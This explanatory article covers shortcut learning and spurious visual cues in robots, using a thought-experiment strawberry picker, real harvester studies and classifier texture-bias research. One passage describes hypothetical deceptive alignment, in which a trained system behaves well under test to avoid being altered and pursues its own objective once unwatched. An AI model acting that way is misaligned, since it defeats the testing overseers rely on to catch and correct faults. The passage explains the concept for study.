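# Spurious visual cues in robots: the strawberry picker, the red nose and the street lamp

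## The strawberry-picking robot and the terms needed to discuss it

A spurious visual cue is a visible property, such as a colour, shape, gleam or background, that appeared with the right object during a machine's training but does not reliably appear with it elsewhere. Robots that learn from camera images can come to depend on such cues. They may perform well throughout training and then, in a new place or under different light, act with the same skill on the wrong object. Computer-vision researchers have studied the problem extensively, but robotics researchers have only recently begun to pay attention to it, according to *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026).

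### The story

Scott Alexander illustrates the problem with an imagined robot in *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, a post published on his blog Astral Codex Ten on 11 April 2022. Engineers put the robot among strawberry plants and reward it each time berries land in a bucket. It moves aimlessly at first but eventually picks very well. If all the training took place on sunny days, however, the robot may have learned to find the metal bucket by its gleam in the sunlight. One evening, a street lamp is the brightest thing around, and the robot throws the strawberries at it. The engineers retrain the robot in many kinds of light until the berries go into the bucket every time. Then a man with a big red nose walks onto the field, and the robot pulls off his nose and puts it in the bucket. Alexander notes that the engineers could have taught the robot to leave the man alone if someone like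 him had been present during training, but nobody can be sure that training has covered every way in which surroundings vary.

The story is a thought experiment. Alexander built no robot, ran no trial and gave no figure for how often such errors occur, and he doesn't discuss real fruit-picking machines. The story can show that a robot could perform well in training while following a rule that fails later, but experiments are needed to find out how likely a learning system is to pick up such a rule.

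Alexander wrote the post to explain an obscure internet joke about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. His main source was *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, which contains a toy example much like his own. An agent (a program that chooses actions) is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red, so reaching a door is the same as reaching something red. In mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may still go to the doors, go to the red objects instead, or do nothing useful. Alexander's version adds a successful repair, then an error that the repair did not fix.

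### Policy, reward and cue

A policy is the rule that turns what a robot observes into actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines it as a mapping from states to actions. The strawberry picker's policy turns camera images into arm movements. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The robot observes the state of its surroundings, acts, and then observes the next state and a reward, which is a single number. Training adjusts the policy to make actions that lead to reward more likely. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Alexander gives no numbers, but the natural choice for his story is a reward of 1 for a berry in the bucket and 0 for anything else.

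That reward is sound, since a berry thrown at a street lamp earns nothing. The robot failed in the lamp and nose episodes because it relied on the wrong visual cues. In the same post, Alexander mentions a different failure, caused by what the engineers chose to count, in which the robot cuts strawberries into little pieces so that it is credited with picking more.

What it went by is a cue, a visible property that a system uses to decide what to do. The gleam served as a cue for where to put the berries, and redness and roundness served as cues for what to pick. Relying on cues is no defect in itself, because a robot that works from camera images has nothing else to go on. The trouble starts when rules based on different cues produce the same behaviour throughout training. Take "go to the bucket" and "go to the brightest thing" as candidate rules for where a berry should end up:

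| Scene | Brightest thing in view | Result of "go to the bucket" | Result of "go to the brightest thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny field (training) | The bucket | Berry in the bucket, reward 1 | Berry in the bucket, reward 1 |
| Evening field with a street lamp (later) | The lamp | Berry in the bucket, reward 1 | Berry thrown at the lamp, reward 0 |

A thousand throws in the sun earn a total reward of 1,000 under either rule, and more sunny throws would not separate the two. Training selects between policies only by reward, so throws on sunny days can't make it favor the intended one. A single evening throw earns different rewards under the two rules, provided that the lamp and the bucket are in different places.

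This situation, in which several different rules fit the training data equally well, is called underspecification. In practice there are far more than two such rules. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one training finds. Hubinger and colleagues conclude from the same fact that when many objectives fit a training environment equally well, there are many more ways to end up with a wrong objective than with the right one. The number of wrong objectives does not determine how likely a wrong one is, however, because training favours some rules, particularly those that are easy to learn.

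Two goals can remain tied even when the data contain a clue about which one is rewarded. In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always switches on a light ten seconds later, nothing else switches it on, and the reward depends on the light. A system that pursues button presses behaves identically to one that pursues light, so a procedure that selects systems by their behaviour cannot choose between them. But an observer could tell from the ten-second delay alone that the reward depends on the light.

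### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

In a sunny field, the position of the brightest object is correlated with the position of the bucket. Whether that correlation counts as spurious depends on the definition. Bell and Wang explain that statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other and the link comes from chance or from a third variable. High tides and bright nights are correlated in this way because the phase of the moon influences both. Yet the link is stable, and a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well. Machine-learning researchers apply looser criteria. Bell and Wang began with 65 papers and found very few that relied on a formal causal definition. They identify four judgments that researchers make instead: whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it carries over to new data, whether a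 human would use it, and whether using it does harm.

A robot that has to work in a field it has not seen most needs what it learned to carry over to new data. The useful sense of "spurious correlation" is therefore a link between a cue and the right answer that holds in the training data but not in general. The gleam is such a cue because it depends on sunlight, so its link to the right answer fails after sunset.

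A shortcut is a learned rule that relies on a spurious correlation, so it works in training but fails when the correlation no longer holds. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, which applied it to various failures that researchers had discussed under other names, such as dataset bias. The paper sorts decision rules by the tests they pass. Many possible rules fail even on the training data. Some work there but fail on new examples of the same kind, which is overfitting. Others work on new examples too, and these include both shortcuts and the rule the designers intended. Only systematically different data can distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule.

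Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a small neural network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The images could therefore be sorted in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its performance fell to chance when Geirhos and colleagues broke the link between location and category, which showed that it had learned location. A convolutional network, which is designed to treat a shape the same way wherever it appears, could not have taken this shortcut, although shape and size would still have been correlated.

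### Tests that break the correlation

The change in layout between the two sets of star and moon pictures is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which a system learned and those it encounters later. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses situations unlike the training data, and researchers often design one so that following a suspected cue gives the wrong answer. Engineers commonly set aside a random part of their data for testing, but this cannot expose such a cue. A random tenth of the strawberry robot's sunny recordings contains only sunny recordings, so the rule "go to the brightest thing" still passes.

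Geirhos and colleagues say a good out-of-distribution (OOD) test should have a clear shift and a well-defined right answer, and be hard enough that most current models struggle. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) build such a test for robots that follow written instructions by swapping the cues between tasks. If task A always came with cue A in training and task B with cue B, they pair task A with cue B and task B with cue A, and watch whether the robot follows the task or the cue. The equivalent test for the strawberry picker would put the bucket in the shade, with something bright a few metres away.

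Animal psychologists have long had to take the same precaution. Geirhos and colleagues recount an anecdote, which one of them heard in the early 1990s, about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour. This was surprising because rats have at best crude colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

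Such tests work only if a system behaves the same way under test as it does elsewhere, and Alexander's post is mainly about systems for which that might not be true. If the picker is a set of reflexes, engineers who test it at night beside a street lamp will see it throw a berry at the lamp, and they can train the habit away. Hubinger and colleagues consider a different kind of system, a mesa-optimizer, which is produced by training and itself searches for plans that score well on its own objective. A very capable mesa-optimizer whose objective was to get berries near light sources might work out that the engineers would alter it if it threw a berry at the lamp. It might then put the berry in the bucket during the test and aim at lamps once nobody was watching. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and describe it as hypothetical. In their analysis, it requires an objective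 that extends beyond the system's next adjustment, some model of what the training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of alteration will end. Alexander wrote in 2022 that, as far as anyone knew, no full mesa-optimizer existed. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann later argued in a position paper that future general-purpose systems could learn to act deceptively if developers trained them like the most capable models of the day. Reflexes are enough to explain both the lamp episode and the nose episode.

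### The formal condition for a shortcut

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, state the condition precisely. They treat what a robot observes, *x*, as the product of several factors. The task-relevant factors, *u*, determine the right action *y*. The irrelevant factors, *v*, which might include the background or the position of the camera, have no influence on it. A shortcut becomes available when the two are dependent in the training data:

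p(u, v) ≠ p(u) p(v)

Knowing one factor helps to predict the other. A policy π has taken the shortcut when its actions depend on *v*, so that π(y | x) ≠ π(y | u).

In a simplified strawberry field, the bucket stands on the left or right spot equally often, and the robot chooses which spot to throw at. The factor *u* is the spot with the bucket, and *v* is the brighter spot. On sunny days the bucket gleams, which makes its spot the brighter one. The probability that the bucket is on the left is 1/2, as is the probability that the left spot is brighter. If the factors were independent, both would be "left" in 1/4 of the scenes, but both are "left" in 1/2 of them, and choosing the brighter spot earns as much reward as choosing the bucket. If the engineers instead train the robot only in the evening and toss a coin to decide which spot a lamp shines on, each of the four combinations occurs in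 1/4 of the scenes. The two sides of the formula are then equal, and a robot that chooses the brighter spot earns a reward on only half its throws.

Real training data are more likely to fall somewhere between. If 95 scenes in 100 are sunny and 5 are evenings with the randomly placed lamp, the brighter spot holds the bucket in 97.5 per cent of scenes. Aiming at the brighter spot is now worse than recognising the bucket, but only by 2.5 throws in a hundred, which an average score could easily hide. A policy can therefore learn a shortcut even from an imperfect correlation. A strong correlation also does not guarantee that a policy will use it. If a robot trained only in the sun still learned to recognise buckets, it would have no shortcut.

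*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) gives a stricter definition, from the neighbouring field of automatically choosing a suitable program for an optimisation problem. It calls a feature spurious if, in training, the feature carries information about the right answer that the core feature lacks, but carries no such information in later use. By this definition, the gleam is not spurious where the camera shows the bucket clearly, because the bucket's position already settles where to throw. Where the bucket is a grey blur at the edge of the image, the gleam does add information, and a robot that uses it will earn more reward in training than one that does not. The condition of Xing and colleagues covers both situations and suits Alexander's story better, because his robot can go wrong even when the gleam brings no advantage over looking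 for the bucket.

### Why gleam and redness are different errors

The condition fits the lamp episode directly, but the nose episode only after some adjustment. Gleam belongs among the irrelevant factors *v*, because a rusty bucket is still the right place for the berries and a polished car is not. Redness and roundness belong to *u*, because they are real evidence of a ripe strawberry, and a robot that ignored colour would pick green ones. But they are not sufficient, since a tomato or a nose can also be red and round. The robot used only part of *u* and ignored the rest, such as the seeds and the green cap. This worked in the strawberry patch because everything red and round there was a strawberry.

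Joshi, Pan and He (2022) express the difference as two probabilities in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature in an example that has it would change the right answer. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example that lacks it would produce the answer. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, since the review stays just as favourable with another name in its place. The word "not" often scores high on necessity, because removing it can reverse what a sentence implies, but low on sufficiency, because its presence alone does little to determine the answer. In the strawberry field, gleam resembles the director's name, because the berries would still belong in the bucket if the metal were dull. Redness resembles "not", because the robot should leave a ripe berry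 on the plant if its colour were changed to green, but painting a ball red does not make it fruit.

Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, though they admit that this may be too strict, since context can modify the effect of almost any feature. Gleam and redness are both spurious by this definition because neither is sufficient, but they differ in their probability of necessity. A system should ignore a spurious cue with a low probability of necessity, like gleam, and should use one with a high probability, like redness, together with other cues. Image classifiers make both kinds of mistake. Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers that rely on grass to recognise cows, which resembles the error with the gleam, and classifiers that mistake a cat with an elephant's skin texture for an elephant, which is closer to the error with the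 nose.

Each error needs its own test. To test whether the robot relies on gleam, engineers can polish or dull the bucket and see whether its behaviour changes. The same method doesn't work for redness, because a good picker should respond when the colour changes. Engineers instead need red objects that the robot should not pick, such as red balls placed among the plants. Joshi and colleagues warn that test items of this kind introduce new properties, so the result depends on which items the testers choose. They tested a language model, RoBERTa-large, on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models tend to predict that it does when the sentences share most of their words. On pairs with many shared words where the right answer was no, RoBERTa-large scored 93.6 per cent when the pairs came from the same collection as its training data, but 56.2 per cent on a purpose-built set with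 rarer grammatical constructions. By analogy, a robot that leaves red balls alone might still reach for a red nose.

The remedies also differ. Varied lighting breaks the link between gleam and bucket, so a good rule no longer needs to include gleam, and in the story this repair works. Varied lighting doesn't help with the nose, because the training field contained no red noses. Adding red objects that earn no reward would teach the robot that redness is not enough, but redness would still belong in the rule, and the robot would have to learn which other properties to combine with it. Joshi and colleagues found a similar limit in text. Balancing the training data so that a cue no longer predicts the answer works for irrelevant features, but for features that are necessary but not sufficient, a model's accuracy still varies with the cue.

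## Real fruit harvesters: colour, sunlight and mistaken fruit

Alexander's robot learned its whole job, from camera image to throw, by trial and error. Most strawberry harvesters in the research literature split the job in two. A neural network trained on labelled photographs finds the fruit, and a program written by engineers moves the arm. A misleading visual cue can therefore cause an error only at the steps that depend on how things look.

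### From camera image to punnet

Rajendran, Debnath and colleagues (2023) describe the typical machine in *Towards Autonomous Selective Harvesting*, a review of the field. It has an arm with a picking tool, a mobile platform, cameras, computers and something to collect the fruit in. Parsa, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Strawberry Picking Robotic System*, describe one harvester in enough detail to follow a berry from the plant to the punnet, the small box in which shops sell strawberries:

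1. The platform stops beside the plants, and a camera records a colour image along with the distance to each point in it. A neural network outlines every strawberry in the image.
2. The same network judges ripeness. It labels a berry "pluckable" if it is nearly or fully ripe, and "unpluckable" if it is unripe, overripe or rotten.
3. The network marks the picking point, which is the place on the stem where the blade should cut. The program uses the distance readings to work out where the berry is in space.
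4. The arm moves to a position a set distance in front of the berry. The picking head now blocks the main camera's view, so the program corrects the aim with three small cameras underneath.
5. One pair of fingers pushes neighbouring fruit aside. If the lower cameras confirm that the berry is in the right place, a second pair grips the stem and a blade cuts it.
6. The arm backs away, the program checks that the berry has come with it, and the arm sets the berry down in the punnet.

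The network learned from photographs on which people had marked the berries' outlines, ripeness and picking points. Training adjusted it until its output resembled those marks, a method called supervised learning. The training used no reward for berries that reached the punnet, and the later steps largely follow rules that the engineers chose.

The story departs furthest from practice in the last step. Parsa and colleagues' robot sets its berries down at points that the engineers defined in advance, so it never has to recognise the punnet. Rajendran and colleagues list other arrangements, including a bin on the platform, a conveyor, a tube leading from the picking tool, and a punnet attached to the tool itself. In all of them the arm can deliver the fruit to a known position. A harvester built like this won't throw strawberries at a street lamp, because brightness plays no part in deciding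 where the fruit goes. The engineers left nothing about the container to be learned, so they had no such shortcut to train away. A robot that had to find a loose bucket with its camera would face the problem again.

The error with the red nose is harder to exclude, because the robot chooses what to pick by appearance. If the network labelled a nose as a pluckable strawberry, the robot could go on to try to pick it. Parsa and colleagues' program discards distance readings below 20 cm and above 50 cm. This should rule out a person standing well back from the plants, but not one leaning over them.

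### Finding fruit by colour

The simplest way to find a ripe strawberry is to search the image for red. Parsa and colleagues mention a 2009 detector that did this by setting limits on colour.

A digital image usually stores each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue (R, G and B) between 0 and 255. All three numbers fall when a shadow crosses a berry, so engineers often convert them into hue, saturation and value (HSV). Hue is the position on a colour wheel, saturation is the distance from grey, and value is brightness. On a scale common in image-processing software, the conversion for a pixel in which red is the largest number is:

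V = R

S = 255 × (R − m) / R

H = 30 × (G − B) / (R − m)

Here *m* is the smaller of G and B, and the software adds 180 to H if the result is negative. Red therefore lies at both ends of the hue scale, near 0 and near 180. If a shadow halves R, G and B, the value halves too, but hue and saturation stay the same, which makes HSV attractive for outdoor work.

Yang's (2026) thesis, *Robotic Arm-Based Spectral Sensing for Strawberry Positioning and Non-Destructive Sweetness Measurement*, describes a robot that finds strawberries and estimates how sweet they are. The robot's program counts a pixel as strawberry red if its hue is 0–7 or 172–180, its saturation is at least 120 and its value is between 40 and 230. It also rejects red regions smaller than about 300 pixels. The table applies these limits to four invented objects, each with an invented typical colour and number of pixels that pass the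 colour test.

| Invented object | R, G, B | Hue | Saturation | Value | Red pixels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe berry | 190, 25, 30 | 179 | 221 | 190 | 2,400 | Accepted |
| Red nose | 200, 80, 75 | 1 | 159 | 200 | 3,000 | Accepted |
| Ripe berry in glare | 250, 215, 210 | 4 | 41 | 250 | 150 | Rejected |
| Pale pink hand | 225, 175, 165 | 5 | 68 | 225 | 0 | Rejected |

The nose passes every test. The berry in glare still has a red hue, but it fails on saturation and value, and the thin rim of red around the reflection is too small to count. The reflection adds nearly white light, which raises green and blue along with red and pushes the colour towards grey, so its effect is not simply the reverse of a shadow's.

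Yang's program also tests shape. A region must fill at least 60 per cent of the rectangle drawn around it, its width and height may differ by no more than a factor of two, and its outline must have few dents. A circle fills about 79 per cent of its square and has no dents, so a round nose passes these tests too.

If the program's limits were loosened to accept any saturation above 40 and any value up to 255, the main colour of the berry in glare would pass, but so would the hand, which only the saturation limit had kept out. No adjustment of these limits would exclude the nose without also excluding berries of the same colour and shape.

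### What a trained detector adds

Detectors based on colour limits or other hand-designed features need stable light, according to He, Khanal and colleagues (2023) in *Real-Time Strawberry Detection Based on Improved YOLOv5s Architecture for Robotic Harvesting*. They used a network from the YOLO family instead. YOLO stands for "You Only Look Once", because the network processes the whole image in a single pass. It returns boxes, each with a probability that it contains an object of a given kind. People draw boxes around the strawberries in example images, and training adjusts the numbers in the network's many layers of small image filters until its boxes match theirs, so nobody has to write down what a strawberry looks like.

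Such a detector can combine colour with other properties, and it can learn to recognise berries with white highlights if the training images include them. But it may rely on redness and roundness alone, like the robot in the story, if those are enough to match the labels.

He et al. labelled a strawberry mature if red covered more than three quarters of its surface, and nearly mature if red covered between one third and three quarters.

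He and colleagues dealt with changing light much as the engineers in the story did. They took 1,540 photographs of plants in sun and under cloud, then added brighter, darker or noisier copies to bring the total to 7,935. The detector's mean average precision, which reflects both missed fruit and false detections, was 80.3 per cent overall and 86.6 per cent for mature berries. However, brightening a whole photograph by a fixed amount does not reproduce glare, which whitens one part of a berry and leaves the rest red. All the data, including the tenth set aside for testing, also came from one field near Orlando, Florida, over six days in February 2020, so the score does not show how the detector would perform on another farm.

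### Sunlight in the field

Parsa and colleagues tested their harvester on three varieties of strawberry, in research polytunnels in 2021 and in a commercial glasshouse in 2022. In 18 runs, people counted 163 berries that were ready to pick. The network missed 8 of them (4.9 per cent), and the robot put 135 (83 per cent) into the punnet undamaged. A successful pick took 28.2 seconds on average.

Sunlight interfered mainly with the robot's checks on its own work. There were 66 failures in the trials. In 26 of them, the picking head had reached the right place, but the program did not recognise the berry and never gave the command to cut. In another 6, the robot cut the stem but failed to confirm that it was holding the berry, and did not deliver it. The remaining failures were 17 errors of position, 9 of gripping or cutting, and the 8 undetected berries. Parsa and colleagues name glare as one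 reason for the failed checks, but do not say how many of the 32 it caused. Strawberries are shiny, and when the sun was at certain angles, the lower cameras recorded bright pixels where the program required red ones.

Gleam draws the robot to the wrong place in the story, but in these trials it made the robot miss fruit that was already between its fingers. The grower loses some berries as a result, but nothing else is at risk. The same checks would give little protection against the opposite error, because a program that tests for red pixels may well accept a red object that is not a strawberry.

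Parsa and colleagues report 95 per cent accuracy in detecting ripeness, but this is the share of ripe berries that the network found, so it does not count unready berries mistaken for ripe ones. The test sections held another 214 berries that were not ready to pick, and the trial counts do not show how many of these the robot cut by mistake. Tests on photographs give some indication. In one of the two image collections, which contained few unpluckable berries, the network scored about 94 out of 100 on pluckable fruit and 61 on unpluckable fruit. In the other, where most berries were unpluckable, it scored 72 and 78. Parsa and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of examples.

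Beldek, Sariyildiz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensing-based Robustness Challenges in Agricultural Robotic Harvesting*, studied detection separately from picking. They pointed a camera down at a metal grid from about 60 cm and laid out six apples and six oranges in ten patterns, with and without leaves and other clutter. They did this in a laboratory, in the shade of trees and in direct sun. Their detector, YOLOv8, had been trained on a general collection of everyday photographs, not on their fruit.

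They also tried HSV limits. Indoors, on a plain background, these found every fruit. When leaves of a similar colour lay among the fruit, the program drew outlines on the leaves. Outdoors the method failed almost completely, so only YOLOv8 went through the full set of outdoor tests. It found 100 per cent of the fruit indoors, 89.2 per cent in shade and 69.15 per cent in direct sun. The averages hide large differences:

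| Fruit and background | Indoors | Shade | Direct sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples, plain | 100% | 96.7% | 78.3% |
| Apples, cluttered | 100% | 98.3% | 75% |
| Oranges, plain | 100% | 86.7% | 35% |
| Oranges, cluttered | 100% | 75% | 88.3% |

Clutter made little difference to apples. With clutter, the rate for oranges was lower in shade but much higher in sun, although Beldek and colleagues write that clutter hurt the detection of oranges. They do not explain the 35 per cent, which pulls the average for direct sun down from about 80 per cent to 69. Each condition gave only 60 chances to detect a fruit, from six fruit in ten patterns. The sunny and shaded tests also took place at different sites on different days, so sunlight may not account for the whole gap. The study is good evidence that a detector with a perfect laboratory score can do much worse outdoors, but it gives only a weak indication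 of the size of the drop.

The kinds of mistake are more informative than the rates. In the shade, the detector labelled some oranges as apples and some apples as sports balls, which Beldek and colleagues attributed to their similar shapes. In the sun, it mistook a shadow for an object. A harvester that mistook an apple for a ball would miss a fruit. To repeat the error in the story, it would have to mistake a ball for fruit and pick it. The detector might also make that mistake, but the experiment could not test this because there were no balls on the grid.

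### Strawberry robots in 2026

Two robots described in 2026 start from YOLOv11, a later member of the same family, and add further checks. *Vision-Based Early Fault Diagnosis and Self-Recovery for Strawberry Harvesting Robots* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents the first, a harvester called HarvestFlex. Its network outlines each strawberry and scores its ripeness, and the program selects berries above a set score. A soft gripper then inflates, rises around the berry from below, deflates to hold it and snaps it off the stem. A full cycle takes about 10.8 seconds.

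Sun and colleagues concentrated on handling failed steps. The network detects the gripper and the berry in the same image, and the program corrects the aim if they are more than 10 mm out of line. This correction reduced the average sideways error from 11.5 mm to about 3.1 mm. A camera 3 mm wide at the base of the gripper then shows what the gripper has closed on, and a second network classifies the picture as showing a ripe strawberry, an unripe strawberry or no strawberry. If two pictures in a row show an unripe berry or an empty gripper, the robot lets go and moves on, which cuts the cycle to about 5 seconds. A third network predicts whether the berry is about to slip, so that the gripper can take hold again. This recovered 26 of 32 slipping berries.

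The network that checks the grip made no errors on photographs set aside from the same collection. The working robot responded correctly in 27 of 30 empty grasps and 30 of 33 grasps of unripe fruit, or about 90 per cent. Part of the gap may come from the need to react within a fraction of a second, but Sun and colleagues also mention difficult cases in which only the tip of a berry was inside the gripper. Light remains a problem for HarvestFlex too, although the training images covered different weather, night-time and LED lighting. Changes in lighting made the detected outlines jump or briefly disappear, which delayed corrections to the robot's aim.

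The robot checks its grip after contact, but this check would not necessarily catch a mistaken object. The network's three classes all concern strawberries, so it has to assign a red ball or a nose to one of them. If it classified the object as "ripe strawberry", the robot would go on to snap the object off. Sun and colleagues do not report any tests with such objects.

Yang's robot applies the colour limits described above after a YOLO detector has drawn a box around a likely strawberry. The program looks for red inside the box to find the middle of the fruit. This excludes most of the background, where colour limits do badly. In 42 trials, the robot detected the strawberry and reached a suitable distance from it 40 times, and completed the sweetness measurement 37 times.

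If the second stage finds no suitable red region, perhaps because of a reflection, the program still aims at the middle of the box. This lets it target the berry in glare listed in the table above, but would also make it aim at a pale hand if a box were drawn around one by mistake. As a later safeguard, Yang adds a slower detector called RetinaNet, which produces fewer false detections and can confirm the target as the arm approaches.

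Yang also tried a robot much closer to the one in the story, controlled by a vision-language-action (VLA) model. This kind of robot policy is built on a model pretrained on images and text, and it turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It has no separate steps for detection, position and motion that an engineer could inspect. In 50 attempts to approach a strawberry, the robot succeeded about 40 per cent of the time, while the conventional system completed the full sequence 88 per cent of the time. Yang blames the small amount of training data and unsteady control close to the fruit. The comparison is preliminary, but it suggests why builders of fruit robots still prefer a programmed sequence, which works with less data and lets them find the step responsible for a failure.

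### Commercial use and people within reach

Growers have good reason to want such machines, since picking accounts for more than a quarter of the cost of producing strawberries, according to Rajendran and colleagues. Public bodies and private firms have invested in robotic harvesting for over a decade. Even so, Parsa and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no commercially viable robot for picking strawberries selectively yet existed. The parts for their own machine cost about £25,000, and a person had to push it along its rails in the glasshouse. In 2025, Beldek and colleagues still described developing a commercially viable fruit picker as a challenging problem. Sun and colleagues, who tested HarvestFlex on a farm in Beijing, wrote in 2026 that frequent interruptions severely limit how long current harvesters can work. These judgments come from researchers proposing solutions to the problems they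 describe, and none of the papers gives a count of the robots that growers have bought or hired.

Parsa and colleagues, Sun and colleagues and Yang report no case in which a robot gripped a person. Their trials add up to only a few hundred picking attempts, mostly with the developers close by, so they are weak evidence of how often it might happen in years of farm work. The closest case to the red nose is in Yang's thesis, where the detector occasionally identified the operator's hand as a strawberry when it worked with small images of 240 by 180 pixels. At that resolution a hand and a berry may differ by little more than colour and a rough outline. The robot did not grasp the hand; it is designed to stop about 18 cm from the fruit and measure it from there. A harvester with the same detector would have closed its gripper at the end of the approach, unless a later check had stopped it.

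## Image classifiers that rely on texture and background

Yang's detector mistook the operator's hand for a strawberry, but the mistake alone did not show why. The cause could have been the hand's colour, its rough outline or something in the background. To find out which cue a system uses, researchers have to change one property of an image, keep the others the same, and see whether the system's answer changes. They have done much of this work on image classifiers, networks that assign each photograph to one of a fixed list of categories.

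To test which cues a classifier relies on, researchers can make images in which two cues point to different answers, remove one cue at a time, or show the same kind of object against other backgrounds. They can also draw a heat map of the parts of an image that influenced the classifier's answer. These methods measure different things, so a classifier can appear to depend on texture by one method and on shape by another.

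### A cat's outline with an elephant's skin

The best-known images with conflicting cues come from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). CNNs are convolutional neural networks, and ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs commonly used to train them. Many researchers believed that these networks recognise objects by combining edges into larger and larger shapes, but Geirhos and colleagues suspected that surface texture mattered more.

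They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One image has the outline of a cat and the wrinkled skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such images from 16 everyday categories, including bottles, clocks and trucks. To make sure each cue was recognisable by itself, they used only pictures of objects and textures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

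People and networks judged the same images. Each person saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by visual noise that limited further processing by the brain. They then clicked on one of 16 icons. They were told there was no right or wrong answer. For the cat with elephant skin, "cat" counted as a choice by shape and "elephant" as a choice by texture.

People classified the images by shape 95.9 per cent of the time. The networks mostly classified them by texture, with shape accounting for 42.9 per cent of answers from AlexNet, 31.2 per cent from GoogLeNet, 22.1 per cent from ResNet-50 and 17.2 per cent from VGG-16. These percentages exclude the many answers that matched neither category, which were common because a substantial fraction of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

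The reliance on texture may come more from ImageNet than from the networks themselves. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of most objects. The right category was still among its top five predictions for 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs. Because small details are enough to reach this accuracy, training on ImageNet does little to make a network learn outlines.

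To encourage the network to use shape, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. The small-patch network reached only 10 per cent accuracy when trained and tested on these stylized images. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them chose by shape 81 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent after normal training.

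This remedy works like the varied lighting in Alexander's story. But the ResNet-50 trained only on stylized images classified 60.2 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 76.1 per cent for the standard one. Training on both kinds of image, with a final round on ordinary photographs, raised accuracy to 76.7 per cent. A detector built on that network also improved, from a mean average precision of 70.7 to 75.1.

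### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute both the method and the conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the "texture" in the conflicting images also included colour and small contours. Style transfer applied it to the background as well as the object, so the texture category covered more of the picture. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape. Each of these flaws could exaggerate the difference between people and networks.

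Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, rather than setting cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy fell. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories. They disturbed shape by cutting each photograph into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. They reduced texture by smoothing out fine detail while largely preserving strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. They tested twenty people and a dozen networks, and this time the people chose from written category names.

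The table shows some of the results. Each figure is the accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of the accuracy on the originals. CLIP is a model trained on images and captions.

| Observer | Outline shuffled (3 × 3) | Small parts shuffled (6 × 6) | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
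| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Smoothing the texture reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-50 with basic training by about a fifth, while shuffling small parts reduced it by almost three quarters. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, the contours of an object's parts. This dependence can change with training, since the same architecture did much better with a modern training recipe.

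Comparing one column with another is risky, however, because the alterations were not equally severe. In Burgert and colleagues' checks on their method, the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18 per cent of the shape information in a photograph, but the smoothing left about 52 per cent of the texture. Stronger smoothing might have reduced accuracy further. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. Comparisons within a column are safer because people and networks saw the same photographs, though training on similarly altered images may have given some of the networks an advantage.

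### Why the two tests disagree

Even a perfect version of each test could give a different answer. Suppose that a classifier awards points to each category, three for a matching texture and two for a matching shape, and chooses the category with the most points:

| Image | Points for "cat" | Points for "elephant" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 5 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat with its texture removed | 2 | 0 | Cat |
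| Cat with its shape removed | 3 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat's shape with elephant's texture | 2 | 3 | Elephant |

In the conflict test, this invented classifier always classifies by texture. In the suppression test, it loses no accuracy without texture, because shape is enough when nothing in the image suggests another category. Neither result implies the other, because a conflict test measures which cue determines the answer when two disagree, while a suppression test measures whether the classifier stays accurate without a cue.

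If engineers tested the strawberry robot by dulling the bucket, they would be running a suppression test. A robot that gave most weight to gleam but could also recognise a bucket would pass, yet it would still throw a berry at a street lamp when both the lamp and the bucket were in view.

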